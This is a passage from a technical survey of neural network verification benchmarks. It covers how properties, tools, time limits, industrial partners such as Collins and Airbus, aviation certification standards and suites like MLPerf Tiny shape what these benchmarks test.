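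Sometimes the application naturally bounds the inputs. The CERN team gave each of the three input temperatures a limited range and one decimal place. The first runs from 20.0 to 25.0 degrees, so it has 51 values. The other two have 41 and 131, which gives 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 possible inputs.

The range in ml4acopf has less to do with the application. Its builders start from a pattern of demand for which a feasible solution exists, then let the demand vary around it. They acknowledge that this variation does not exactly match physical laws, so a counterexample may be a situation that no real grid could be in. They also ran a simple attack, which adjusts the input step by step towards a violation, and chose the size of the variation and the tolerated violation partly so that this attack fails. This makes the test problem more interesting, but a grid operator would base the tolerance on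 the limits of the equipment.

The specification for a database index needs many ranges because the correct position varies by key. The benchmark's index has about 150,000 specification entries, each pairing an input interval with an output interval. Image benchmarks typically have one small region per instance, so they don't test how a tool handles this many entries.

### What the tools cannot read

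Lin and colleagues publish two versions of NN4SysBench. The "vanilla" version keeps the original networks and the properties that should be verified. The "compatible" version changes both so that current tools can process them.

The database index needed the biggest change. The original design is a tree of small models. A model at the top looks at the key k and predicts which model in the next layer should handle it:

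position = h_i(k), where i = g(k)

Here, g is the model at the top and h₁, h₂, … are the models below it. The output of g determines which weights the program uses next. The VNN-COMP format has no convenient way to describe such a switch, and many tools do not support one. Lin and colleagues replaced the whole tree with a single larger network trained on 150,000 keys.

The new network does the same job, but the original designers had chosen a tree because a single network is harder to train and needs more resources. In the original, a program uses a predicted number to select an entry from a list, and may read the wrong memory if the number is out of range. Software verifiers are good at finding this type of error, but it can't occur in the compatible version.

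For other properties, the team connected copies of a network:

- Monotonicity involves two inputs, whereas the tools expect one. The team placed two copies of the network side by side, fed half of a double-length input to each and subtracted one output from the other. The property then only has to limit the sign of the difference.
- Congestion control, which decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet, has a property about time. If the connection stays good, the sending rate must eventually rise. The team linked several copies in a chain, each passing its output to the next, and required a rise after a fixed number of steps.
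- A learned Bloom filter, which guesses whether an item belongs to a set, may make a limited share of mistakes. The team divided a map into 100 × 100 cells, verified each one separately and counted the safe ones. This underestimates the safe area, because one bad point makes a whole cell unsafe.

Lin and colleagues ran two neural network verifiers, α,β-CROWN with a GPU and Marabou without one, on the compatible version. The table gives the range of average times in seconds across the networks and properties. Each average covers ten instances, with a time limit of 180 seconds.

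| The network predicts | Trained weights | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| where a database record is | 33,000–66,000 | 3.1–92.6 | 0.6–1.2, only with the fewest entries |
| how many rows a query returns | 103,000–25 million | 12.3–150.0 | could not verify |
| whether an item is in a set | 133,000 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| how fast to send data | 600–4,100 | 2.2–4.0 | 0.02–0.23, except chains |
| which job a cluster runs next | 3,000 | 9.7–26.3 | 10.8 for one property, time limit for the other |
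| which video resolution to load | 103,000–527,000 | 5.0–8.9 | 1.9, only the smallest network without copies |

Across applications, the number of weights does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The job scheduler has only 3,000 weights but takes α,β-CROWN longer than a video network with 527,000, possibly because the scheduler has 4,300 inputs and a much longer chain of operations. Verifying the smaller index network takes an average of 3.1 seconds for the smallest set of entries and 72.5 seconds for the largest, although the weights are the same.

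These results do not cover the vanilla version. Neither verifier could process the compatible chains for job scheduling and video streaming, because α,β-CROWN did not support one of their operators and Marabou did not support several.

In ml4acopf, the obstacle was the property. Alternating current obeys equations with sines and cosines. In a simple model of a line with conductance g and susceptance b, the power that flows from node 1 to node 2 is

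P = g·V₁² − V₁·V₂·(g·cos δ + b·sin δ),

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages and δ is the difference between their phase angles. To check whether a predicted solution respects the line's limit, a tool has to evaluate such an expression. VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, but ONNX does. The builders therefore moved the check into the network file. If f is the network that predicts the solution and c computes how far that solution violates a constraint, the file contains

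N(x) = c(x, f(x)),

and the property is simply N(x) ≤ t, with t as the tolerance. There are four kinds of constraint: the power at every node must balance, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits.

This keeps the physics that a simpler property would have lost, but the file no longer describes what an operator would run. The part that makes predictions consists of matrix multiplications and ReLU functions, which almost every verifier can handle. The sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids are all in the part that checks the predictions. Only four of the seven tools in the final ranking of VNN-COMP 2025 entered ml4acopf, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Such a file is also awkward for verifying an implementation, because a tool that models the rounding of N also includes the rounding of c, a calculation that exists only for the benchmark.

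This workaround is common. The property in LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, compares the network's output with a formula involving its inputs. VNN-LIB did not allow this comparison, so the benchmark's network has an added connection that copies the inputs to the output.

### One controller, checked as code and as a model

The CERN team checked the same controller in several ways, so its results show what an engineer loses by simplifying. CERN's tool, PLCverif, translates the controller's program into C and passes it to the software verifier CBMC. The engineers then only had to mark the inputs and write the assertions. CBMC repeats each loop a fixed number of times, here up to nine. It also covers two controller cycles, so that a property can relate one cycle to the next.

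To use the neural network verifier nnenum, the team had to copy the weights out of the program by hand and convert them to ONNX. They left out softmax because nnenum could not process it. They also split the controller into one network for the mode and another for the fan speed, because nnenum accepted only networks with one output. As a third method, they expressed the controller as logical formulas for Z3, a general-purpose solver.

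| Property | CBMC on the code | Z3 | nnenum on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a mode is reachable | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s |
| a fan speed is reachable | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s |
| fan speed is right for ventilation | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | not possible |
| monotonicity | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s |
| softmax does not overflow | 11 s | not possible | not possible |
| robustness | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | not possible |

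The first two rows are averages over several modes or speeds. The tools found counterexamples to every property except the one about overflow.

nnenum was thousands of times faster on some properties but could not express half of them. The fan-speed property links the mode to the speed, and after the split no network contained both. (The paper's text nevertheless credits nnenum with the counterexample to this property.) The overflow property is about the implementation only. Mathematically, softmax always returns positive numbers, so a negative result would mean that the program had exceeded the range of its number format. CBMC ruled this out in 11 seconds.

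Testing all 273,921 inputs took 288 seconds, less than CBMC needed for most single properties, and covered all the properties at once. Exhaustive testing was the practical choice for this controller, but only because it has few inputs, each with few possible values. A second decimal place for each temperature would raise the number of combinations to about 261 million, and the test would take about three days at the same speed. The tests also ran in Python and used different number types from the controller, so they are weaker evidence about the implementation than exhaustive tests of the controller code itself would be.

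Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend checking as much as possible on the code, using a neural network verifier when that becomes too slow, and replaying the results in a simulator. A single replay can confirm a counterexample, but replaying cannot confirm a "safe" verdict on the model.

Fink and colleagues, writing about CERN's later experience, agree that checking the final code can reveal bugs introduced by translation. But they conclude that this approach is unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs, because there are too many possible states and floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to analyse. The controller, with 32 hidden neurons, was already difficult for CBMC to analyse.

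### Time limits

Katz and colleagues' tool took about ten days of computing in total for the ACAS Xu instances it solved, including 50 hours for property 6. VNN-COMP's six-hour cap leaves 116 seconds for each of the 186 instances, which is the limit the competition used in 2025.

So the time limit comes from the competition's budget and has nothing to do with aviation. A manufacturer who wants to certify a collision avoidance system could easily wait 50 hours for a proof. The short limit makes it affordable to compare many tools, but it also favours tools that solve easy instances quickly over tools that would eventually solve hard ones.

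The six-hour cap also affects how many instances a builder includes. For safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers, the builders randomly selected 1,080 properties with a limit of 20 seconds each, which adds up to exactly six hours. Other builders run one verifier on the instances and remove those it solves immediately. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but the remaining instances no longer show how hard a typical problem from the application is.

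### Published copies

After a benchmark is published, other people copy, convert and extend it. The copies of the ACAS Xu networks in the VNN-COMP repository, for example, need shifted and rescaled inputs and outputs. MathWorks also reversed the sign of the scores, because its software selects the output with the highest score. The MathWorks description of property 4 gives the intruder a speed of 0 to 400 feet per second, whereas Katz and colleagues specify 700 to 800. An engineer who combines files from different sources could easily verify a different property from the one intended.

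Katz and colleagues applied property 1 to all 45 networks, property 2 to 36 of them, and properties 3 and 4 to 42. Each of the other six properties applies to one network. VNN-COMP extended the benchmark by applying the first four properties to all 45 networks, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances.

MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for a 2026 version of MATLAB, proves 137 of these instances safe, finds counterexamples for 47 and leaves two undecided. The 47 violations look alarming until one compares them with the original paper:

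- 34 are violations of property 2 on networks to which Katz and colleagues had applied it. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst choice when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers had found such violations themselves and judged them acceptable, because the networks strongly prefer to repeat the previous advisory.
- 11 are on networks that the original authors had left out for the property in question. Six of these violate property 3 or 4 on the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. With a minute or more to spare, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.
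- The remaining two violate properties 7 and 8. Katz and colleagues had also found a counterexample to property 8. It exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which they planned to correct by retraining.

All 47 are legitimate test problems, since each instance has a definite answer whether or not the property makes sense for an aircraft. But their number does not measure how dangerous the networks are. Users would be less likely to misread the results if the files included the reason for each property and listed the networks it was meant for.

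The CERN team published more of its material than most teams. *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) contains the original PLC code, the C code for CBMC, and the scripts for nnenum, Z3 and the exhaustive test. With these files, a reader can check whether the odd assertions in the paper are misprints, and a benchmark builder could reuse the controller as a code-level instance.

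### Why ACAS Xu has lasted

The ACAS Xu benchmark does not closely match a fielded system. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (Irfan, Julian and colleagues) describes the ACAS X family as making its decisions with large lookup tables, so the networks are a research alternative to those tables. The benchmark is also model-level, so it contains no avionics code.

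Its properties don't directly address collisions either. Each property concerns a single decision, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation the network faces next. Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most research on these networks has ignored this feedback, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) included the feedback for the five networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude, along with the switching between those networks. The study guaranteed safety in every scenario it proposed, but not in encounters outside those scenarios.

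The benchmark has stayed in use mainly because it is convenient. Each network has about 13,000 weights and five inputs, and uses only the most widely supported operations. All seven ranked tools entered it in VNN-COMP 2025. A person can explain what each property means in a sentence, which is not true of a random change to an image. The benchmark includes safe and unsafe instances, and the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, so researchers could use it to measure progress for years. In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple questions about two of the networks, and the best solver answered three.

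Most of that difficulty has now gone: MATLAB reaches a verdict on 184 of the 186 instances. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University have written ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. They apply it to several benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. The new instances are more difficult for the tools, but they are also less like anything an aircraft would carry.

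## How do industrial partners shape a benchmark?

NN4SysBench was developed without access to safety engineers, so its developers wrote the properties themselves. An industrial partner can supply their expertise, along with data and networks, but it also decides what outsiders may see. Collins Aerospace, an American supplier of aircraft systems, has contributed two benchmarks to VNN-COMP, one unusually well documented and the other with hardly any public description.

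### A predictor of remaining useful life

The remaining useful life of a part is the time left before it wears out. An airline that can predict this time can replace parts when needed instead of at fixed intervals. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present a neural network that predicts remaining useful life for aircraft components such as bearings. The network reads measurements from several sensors over a series of time steps and returns one number.

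The benchmark contains three convolutional networks with 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs, all trained on the same data. It has three types of property:

- **Robustness:** between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% around a test point, and the prediction must stay close to its original value.
- **Monotonicity:** inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20%. An engineer would expect, for example, that stronger signs of wear never lengthen the predicted life.
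- **If-then:** when the inputs lie in given ranges, the prediction must lie in an expected range.

For a network with a single output, a robustness property has the general form

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ δᵢ for i in S, and xᵢ = cᵢ for all other i, implies |f(x) − f(c)| ≤ τ,

where c is the test point, S is the set of inputs that may change, δᵢ is the permitted change and τ is the tolerance. Since S has at most 16 members, at least 96% of the inputs stay fixed. The property therefore covers a disturbance in a few readings, but not noise in all the sensors at once.

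A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test points. Anyone can change the script's random seed to get new instances, which makes it harder for developers to tune a tool to known ones.

Collins's stated aim, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, is to strengthen the interaction between verifier developers and the aerospace industry. Developers entered all seven ranked tools in this benchmark in 2025, and 11 of 13 in 2026. Collins also benefits from the competition. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins researcher Cofer (2023) lists α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and other leading VNN-COMP tools among the methods for making networks trustworthy enough for aircraft.

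Collins researchers have verified the predictor themselves. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) combined a verifier that computes bounds with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. They report that the results confirm the approach is applicable.

### How certification led to these properties

Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard, tracing the code to requirements and measuring how much of it their tests execute. Cofer argues that neither activity helps much with a trained network. Tests can too easily execute all of a network's code, and no single weight or line of code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a requirement. Developers therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

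Cofer breaks this task down into three questions:

- **Generalization:** how does the network respond to inputs that lie between the training examples?
- **Stability:** can a small disturbance around a training example cause a large change in the output?
- **Robustness:** how does the network respond to inputs near the boundary of its operating domain?

The property called "robustness" in the VNN-COMP description of the predictor is therefore closer to what Cofer calls stability, and Kirov and Rollini also call it stability. An engineer who read only the VNN-COMP description could easily count a proof toward the wrong certification objective.

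Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked out how these questions relate to formal verification. Their report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), appeared in April 2023 and uses the bearing predictor as its industrial example. According to EASA, formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, all of which appear in its draft guidance for machine learning. The benchmark's perturbation properties correspond to stability, and its if-then properties correspond most closely to intended behaviour. Monotonicity is a requirement on this particular predictor. The VNN-COMP description mentions no property aimed specifically at the boundary of the operating domain.

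A benchmark instance may capture only part of the original requirement. Ideally, the predictor would be stable for every possible input. Kirov and colleagues replace this global requirement with local ones at the points of a test set, and leave to future work how good the approximation is. The perturbation sizes are also hard to interpret. An engineer would presumably derive a tolerance from a sensor's accuracy, so the range from 5% to 40% was probably chosen to vary the difficulty.

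The partners also had their own interests. According to Cofer, the project's goals included proposing formal methods as a means of meeting certification objectives and positioning Collins as a technology leader. The team therefore had a reason to pick an example on which formal methods would do well. Cofer expects certification to begin with simple networks that read a small number of well-defined sensor values. The predictor is much closer to this kind of network than a vision system is, and its output is used on the ground, for maintenance. However, EASA lists the scalability and applicability of the tools as open challenges, so it did not present the project as a complete success.

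### The second Collins benchmark

Collins's other benchmark is much larger. The table combines figures from Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues. A tool counts as entered if its developers listed the benchmark or said they entered all the benchmarks.

| | Remaining useful life | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3 | 1 |
| Weights | 60,000–262,000 | 1.8 million |
| Inputs | 400–800 | 1.2 million |
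| Instances in 2026 | 62 | 6 |
| Average time limit in 2026 | about 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| Track in 2025 and 2026 | regular | extended |
| Tools entered in 2025 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Tools entered in 2026 | 11 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The overview tables for both years leave the application blank. The network may well be a vision network, but this is a guess. Its number of inputs would fit a colour image of 640 × 640 pixels, which has 1,228,800 values, and its layers are of types common in object detectors. Without knowing the application, an engineer can learn from this benchmark how large a network a tool can handle, but not whether the tool would be useful for a particular product.

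### Who decides which benchmarks enter the regular track?

A benchmark goes into VNN-COMP's regular track if at least half of the teams that enter tools vote for it, and into the extended track if it gets fewer votes but at least one. The organizers score both tracks, and every proposal in 2025 and 2026 received at least one vote. The track still matters because some teams, such as the developers of NeuralSAT, enter only the regular one.

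Teams have an incentive to vote for benchmarks that their tools can already handle. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so a team whose tool cannot read a network scores nothing while a rival may gain 100. The 2026 tracks offer some evidence that teams vote this way. Four new benchmarks, including one on adaptive cruise control, went into the extended track, and all four supply their properties only in VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the regular track also comes in the older format, which the tools already supported.

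However, seven of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 extended track had moved to the regular track a year later, including the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf and an image classifier with 138 million weights. (One table in the 2026 report still shows the old tracks, but it omits the new benchmarks and appears to be a copy from the year before.) Even the α,β-CROWN team, which won in 2025, could not simply vote its own benchmarks into the regular track; three that it had proposed ended up in the extended track that year. There is also a practical argument for letting the teams choose, since the organizers learn little from running a benchmark that hardly any tool can read.

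So the vote seems to delay unfamiliar problems more than it excludes them, although this is based on only two years. Collins's second benchmark is one of the two that did not move.

Simplification before the vote may shape a benchmark more than the vote does. The α,β-CROWN team made the networks in its vision transformer benchmark shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. It also replaced one type of normalization with another. A company that wants many tools to attempt its problem has the same incentive to simplify it.

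### What aviation standards require of an implementation

Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983 (formerly AS6983). It was still unfinished in 2026. Cofer outlines the process in four steps:

1. Define the operating domain and the data, and train the model.
2. Verify the trained model, including its generalization, stability and robustness.
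3. Implement the model with traditional software methods.
4. Show that the implementation preserves the properties of the trained model on the target hardware.

Both Collins benchmarks are model-level, so they belong to the second step. A benchmark for verifying implementations would have to address the fourth.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, show what the later steps involve. Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so crews rely on a pessimistic sum of the weights of the aircraft, fuel, people and cargo. Airbus Helicopters trained a network to estimate the weight during take-off, using data from its worldwide fleet. The network reads 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, at 25 time steps. The team wrote these requirements, among others:

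| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| Performance | on independent test data, the average error is below 3% of the maximum take-off weight |
| Stability | for every permitted input, adding the smallest representable step to all the values changes the output by less than 0.001 |
| Robustness | no intermediate or final result leaves its specified range |
| Execution time | the network takes less than 1 millisecond |
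| Replication | the deployed model returns exactly the same output as the trained model |

"Robustness" has a third meaning here, that the arithmetic does not overflow. "Stability" has also become a requirement about rounding, which a tool that works with real numbers cannot check.

The robustness requirement changed the network itself. The original design was an LSTM, a type of network that processes a time series step by step and carries a memory from one step to the next. It used ReLU, whose output has no upper limit, and the sigmoid function, which requires a slow calculation of an exponential. The engineers replaced both with a function that cuts off values outside a fixed range:

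clamp(a, b, x) = max(min(b, x), a)

The new network keeps its values within known limits, runs faster, and no longer depends on a mathematical library for the exponential function. A benchmark built from a standard LSTM would pose a different verification problem from the one Airbus has.

The engineers then modelled the network in SCADE, a commercial tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from the model. They stored the weights separately so they could retrain the network without changing the code. They ran the program on two targets with different processors and compilers, and verified the result by exact replication and statistics. This is reasonable evidence, but testing can establish exact replication only for the inputs tested. The stability requirement covers every possible combination of 350 numbers, so it would make a good property for a code-level benchmark.

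Requirements for other products may be less strict. Valot and colleagues assume Design Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and chose exact replication, although the standard lets developers specify how much discrepancy they accept. Cars fall under separate standards, chiefly ISO 26262 for functional safety and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence.

### A safety profile for ONNX

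Exact replication is only possible if everyone agrees on what the trained model computes, and an ONNX file does not fully specify this. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) addressed the problem by adding execution details to another exchange format, NNEF, and announced a working group on an ONNX profile for aeronautics. The current effort, SONNX (Safe ONNX), includes Airbus, Thales, ONERA, CEA and the University of Minho.

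*Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, another member, describes the group's recent work. For each operator, the researchers write a high-level specification of the mathematics and a low-level one with the implementation details. They then prove that the low-level specification correctly refines the high-level one and extract code, for example in C. They treat the graph that connects the operators similarly. Its high-level specification permits several orders of execution, and its low-level specification fixes one.

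A benchmark builder could use such a profile to give an ONNX instance one precise meaning. The verified code could also serve as a reference for testing faster implementations, but it would not prove them correct, and companies usually deploy the faster ones. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies one of the group's papers, covers only a subset of the operators.

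The choice of contact within a company also affects which networks a benchmark contains. Dumitru Potop-Butucaru of the French research institute INRIA observes, in the programme of the DATE 2026 workshop *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, that many companies have two machine-learning departments. One researches advanced models, while the other puts rather simple networks onto embedded hardware. A benchmark built with the first department may show where products are heading, but one built with the second is more likely to resemble what the company ships today.

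### What companies contribute and what they withhold

An industrial partner's most valuable contribution is often knowledge that outsiders cannot easily reconstruct. Kirov and Rollini thank Eric DeWind and David Larsen for the bearing data and for feedback on the predictor and its properties. Airbus Helicopters contributed fleet data, a toolchain and avionics computers to its project.

Companies can also supply networks that outsiders could not otherwise examine. Cofer reports on a Boeing collision avoidance network that he and two co-authors checked with the verifier Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that is flying in the same direction and is less than 2,750 metres away. But they found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The second result is a good reason to work with a company's own network instead of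 a retrained substitute.

Much of the documented funding is public. The EU's Horizon Europe programme paid €1,475,400 for MLEAP, a project on approving machine learning in aviation, according to ActuIA. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA. Running a competition is also expensive. The VNN-COMP organizers pay for cloud computers to run all the tools, and in 2026 they published their evaluation platform so that teams could test on their own machines first.

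Companies protect their interests in several ways, and each has a different effect on the benchmark.

The public materials for the bearing predictor consist of the trained models, example properties, test data and the procedures for generating properties. Kirov and Rollini do not list the training data. Verification doesn't require this data, but without it nobody can retrain the network with a different architecture or number format and expect comparable behaviour.

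A company that cannot publish its product's network can train a similar one, a surrogate, for the benchmark. Kirov and Rollini do not describe their networks as taken from a product. Like the ACAS Xu networks and the CERN controller, they are probably best treated as realistic surrogates. EASA reports that even MLEAP, which had an Airbus company in its consortium, used ACAS Xu as one of its three examples, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. A surrogate is useful if it is about as hard to verify as the real network. Outsiders cannot check this, but the company could, by running the same tools on both networks and publishing only the verdicts and running times.

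Material from industrial partners may need review before publication. Cofer's slides carry a notice that they contain no export-controlled technical data, which implies that someone had to consider the question. EASA calls the released ForMuLA report a "public version". An earlier EASA project with the aviation software company Daedalean produced a 113-page public extract, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* acknowledges that the first issue lacked an appendix on whether GPUs can comply with EASA's guidance on airborne hardware and multi-core processors. That appendix was one of the most relevant parts for anyone interested in implementations.

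Several VNN-COMP tools need commercial software such as MATLAB or the optimizer Gurobi. PyRAT is closed source, although academics can get a free research licence. A code-level benchmark has the same problem if its code comes from a commercial generator like SCADE. The builders can publish the generated C files, but users without a licence cannot regenerate them after changing the network.

These restrictions affect code-level benchmarks more than model-level ones. A company can publish a small ONNX file without revealing much about its product, but a faithful copy of the implementation may include its libraries, compiler settings and details of the processor. Some of these belong to suppliers, who would also have to agree to their release. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 partly avoids the problem by taking two of its nine categories from VNN-COMP, as Manino and colleagues explain. The resulting C code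 can be public, but it is not the code a company runs.

### The ARIA project on hardware-level verification

A British project, "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", includes plans to build benchmarks for neural network implementations. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, lists it as active under *Mathematics for Safe AI*. Its leaders are Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, who also led the work on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham. It is one of a group of grants of up to £500,000 each.

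The fullest public description of the project is a job advertisement, the University of Manchester's *Research Associate in AI Verification* (2025). The project addresses the mismatch between the guarantees that neural network verifiers give and the way networks run on hardware. It emphasizes quantization and sampling, which verification often ignores. Sampling means that a digital controller observes the physical world only at intervals. The planned results include algorithms, software tools and benchmarks for assessing implementations "at the software and hardware level".

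Neither ARIA's listing nor the advertisement names an industrial partner or specifies which networks, properties or processors the benchmarks will use. The advertised research post began in September 2025 and runs until the end of February 2027.

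## How is a benchmark built from an industry-standard suite?

A benchmark builder without an industrial partner can start from a suite that companies already use to compare their products. The best known is MLPerf, which the non-profit MLCommons develops. Chip makers, server manufacturers and software companies run the same trained networks on their own systems and publish the speeds. Their engineers also write many of the tests. For example, MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, a notice from April 2026, credits engineers from NVIDIA and Krai with a test for generating video, and engineers from Dell and AMD with one based on the object detector YOLO.

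MLPerf gives the builder networks that industry cares about, along with data and reference programs. However, it measures speed, energy use and average accuracy, and supplies no safety properties, so the builder has to add them.

### What a task contains

Two MLPerf suites are particularly relevant. MLPerf Inference covers systems from small devices to data centres. MLPerf Tiny covers microcontrollers and similar chips. According to MLCommons, these chips typically run at 10 to 250 MHz and need less than 50 milliwatts to run a network.

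Each task combines a network, data, an accuracy threshold and rules. In the first round of MLPerf Inference, as Reddi, Cheng and colleagues explain in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the main image classification task consisted of:

- a reference model, the network ResNet-50 v1.5, with 25.6 million trained weights in 32-bit floating-point format
- a data set, the ImageNet photographs, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels
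- a quality target of 99% of the reference model's accuracy, so a company's version had to label at least 75.70% of the photographs correctly, compared with 76.46% for the original
- rules on what a company may change

In MLPerf's open division, companies may change or retrain the model. The closed division is for direct comparisons, so it forbids retraining and pruning (removing weights), but it accepts any program that is "mathematically equivalent" to the reference. In this division, companies may fuse operations, rearrange data, or replace an exponential with a polynomial approximation. They may also quantize the network, using a small calibration data set from MLPerf to choose the scales. The first round accepted formats from 4-bit integers to 32-bit floating point. A 2024 version of the *Submission Guidelines* keeps the same approach. It requires accuracy of at least 99% or 99.9% of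 the reference, depending on the task, and permits no change to the weights except quantization.

These rules leave open almost everything that a benchmark for implementations has to fix, such as the number format, the order of additions and the algorithm behind each operator. That makes sense for measuring speed, because engineers optimize these choices. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software improvements alone made some tests up to 1.6 times faster between the April and September rounds. A proof about the April program would not necessarily have applied to the September one, even with the same network and chip.

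Networks can also vary for reasons other than the permitted changes. Reddi and colleagues found that people used the name "ResNet-50" for several subtly different networks, so they specified version 1.5. They also describe an object detector whose accuracy score fell from 23.1% to 22.3% when engineers converted it from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, the version for small devices. TensorFlow Lite lacked the usual operator for merging overlapping boxes and used a faster substitute. A verification benchmark should therefore include the converted network itself, not just a reference to the original.

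### Which networks are small enough?

MLPerf Inference now includes models far too large for a software verifier to process. Its smallest model in 2019 had 4.2 million weights, about 25 times as many as the largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The latest round, v6.1, appeared in September 2026 and includes the language models DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion weights, roughly 400,000 times as many as that NeuroCodeBench network. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) also lists two new tests, one in which a model retrieves documents before answering and one for AI agents on edge devices.

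MLPerf Tiny is a much more realistic starting point. Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021) write in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* that more than 50 organizations helped develop it. They considered MLMark, an older suite from the embedded-processor consortium EEMBC, but its models needed far too much memory for microcontrollers. The table combines the paper's descriptions with the task list for v1.3 (the September 2025 round) from MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. The last row shows the largest network in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 for comparison.

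| Task | Network | Parameters | Main operators | Number format | Quality target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | DS-CNN | 38,600 | depthwise separable convolution | 32-bit float or 8-bit integer | 90% correct |
| Image classification | small ResNet | under 100,000 | convolution, addition | 32-bit float or 8-bit integer | 85% correct |
| Person detection | MobileNetV1 | about 211,000 | depthwise separable convolution | 32-bit float or 8-bit integer | 80% correct |
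| Anomaly detection | autoencoder | about 266,000 | fully connected layers, ReLU | 32-bit float or 8-bit integer | AUC of 0.85 |
| Streaming wakeword | 1D DS-CNN | not stated | one-dimensional depthwise separable convolution | not stated | at most 8 false alarms and 8 misses |
| NeuroCodeBench 2.0 | SAT ReLU network | about 170,000 | fully connected layers, ReLU | 32-bit float | none |

A depthwise separable convolution first filters each channel of the input separately, then mixes the channels. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal sound gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one.

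Banbury and colleagues give a parameter count only for the keyword spotter. The autoencoder's count follows from its layer sizes, and the MobileNet figure assumes the standard MobileNetV1 layers with a quarter of the usual channels. The ResNet's file is 96 KB, so it has room for fewer than 100,000 one-byte weights.

The keyword spotter and the ResNet have fewer weights than the largest NeuroCodeBench network, and the other two networks with known counts don't have many more. But that NeuroCodeBench network, which has 170,000 weights, encodes a logical formula and was not trained, so the comparison understates the difference between the suites. Judging by their layer sizes, none of the networks that Manino and colleagues took from VNN-COMP has more than about 70,000 weights.

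The operators also differ. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 includes convolution only as a separate layer with 2 to 10 values, and none of its complete networks is convolutional. A convolution uses the same weights at many positions in an image, so it performs many operations per weight. ResNet-50 performs 8.2 billion operations per image, or about 320 per weight, while a fully connected layer performs about two per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A tool that follows the program operation by operation has to handle all of these operations.

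Benchmarks based on MLPerf Tiny would also cover 8-bit integers, which Banbury and colleagues report were the most common number format in the suite's first round. NeuroCodeBench lacks this format. Manino and colleagues chose converters designed for microcontrollers, but their networks all compute in 32-bit floating point.

Each task in the Tiny suite comes with training scripts, a trained model and C code, and the reference implementation specifies the runtime library, the compiler toolchain and the circuit board. The builder can use these details to specify one exact program. But the suite mostly leaves out the processing before and after the network. The keyword spotter, for instance, takes a 49 × 10 table of precomputed sound features as input instead of a microphone signal.

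### What a quality target leaves open

A quality target applies to an average over a fixed set of examples. The target for image classification in MLPerf Tiny uses 200 images, of which the reference model labels 173 correctly. A company's version needs to label only 170 correctly, and they need not be among the same 173. In principle, it could fix all 27 of the reference model's mistakes and make 30 new ones. It would then disagree with the reference model on 57 of the 200 images and still meet the target.

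Such large disagreement is unlikely in the closed division because both programs start from the same weights. But the target doesn't rule it out, and it covers only images in the test set. It also weights all errors equally, so a person detector that misses everyone in dark clothing could still exceed 80% if few test images showed such people.

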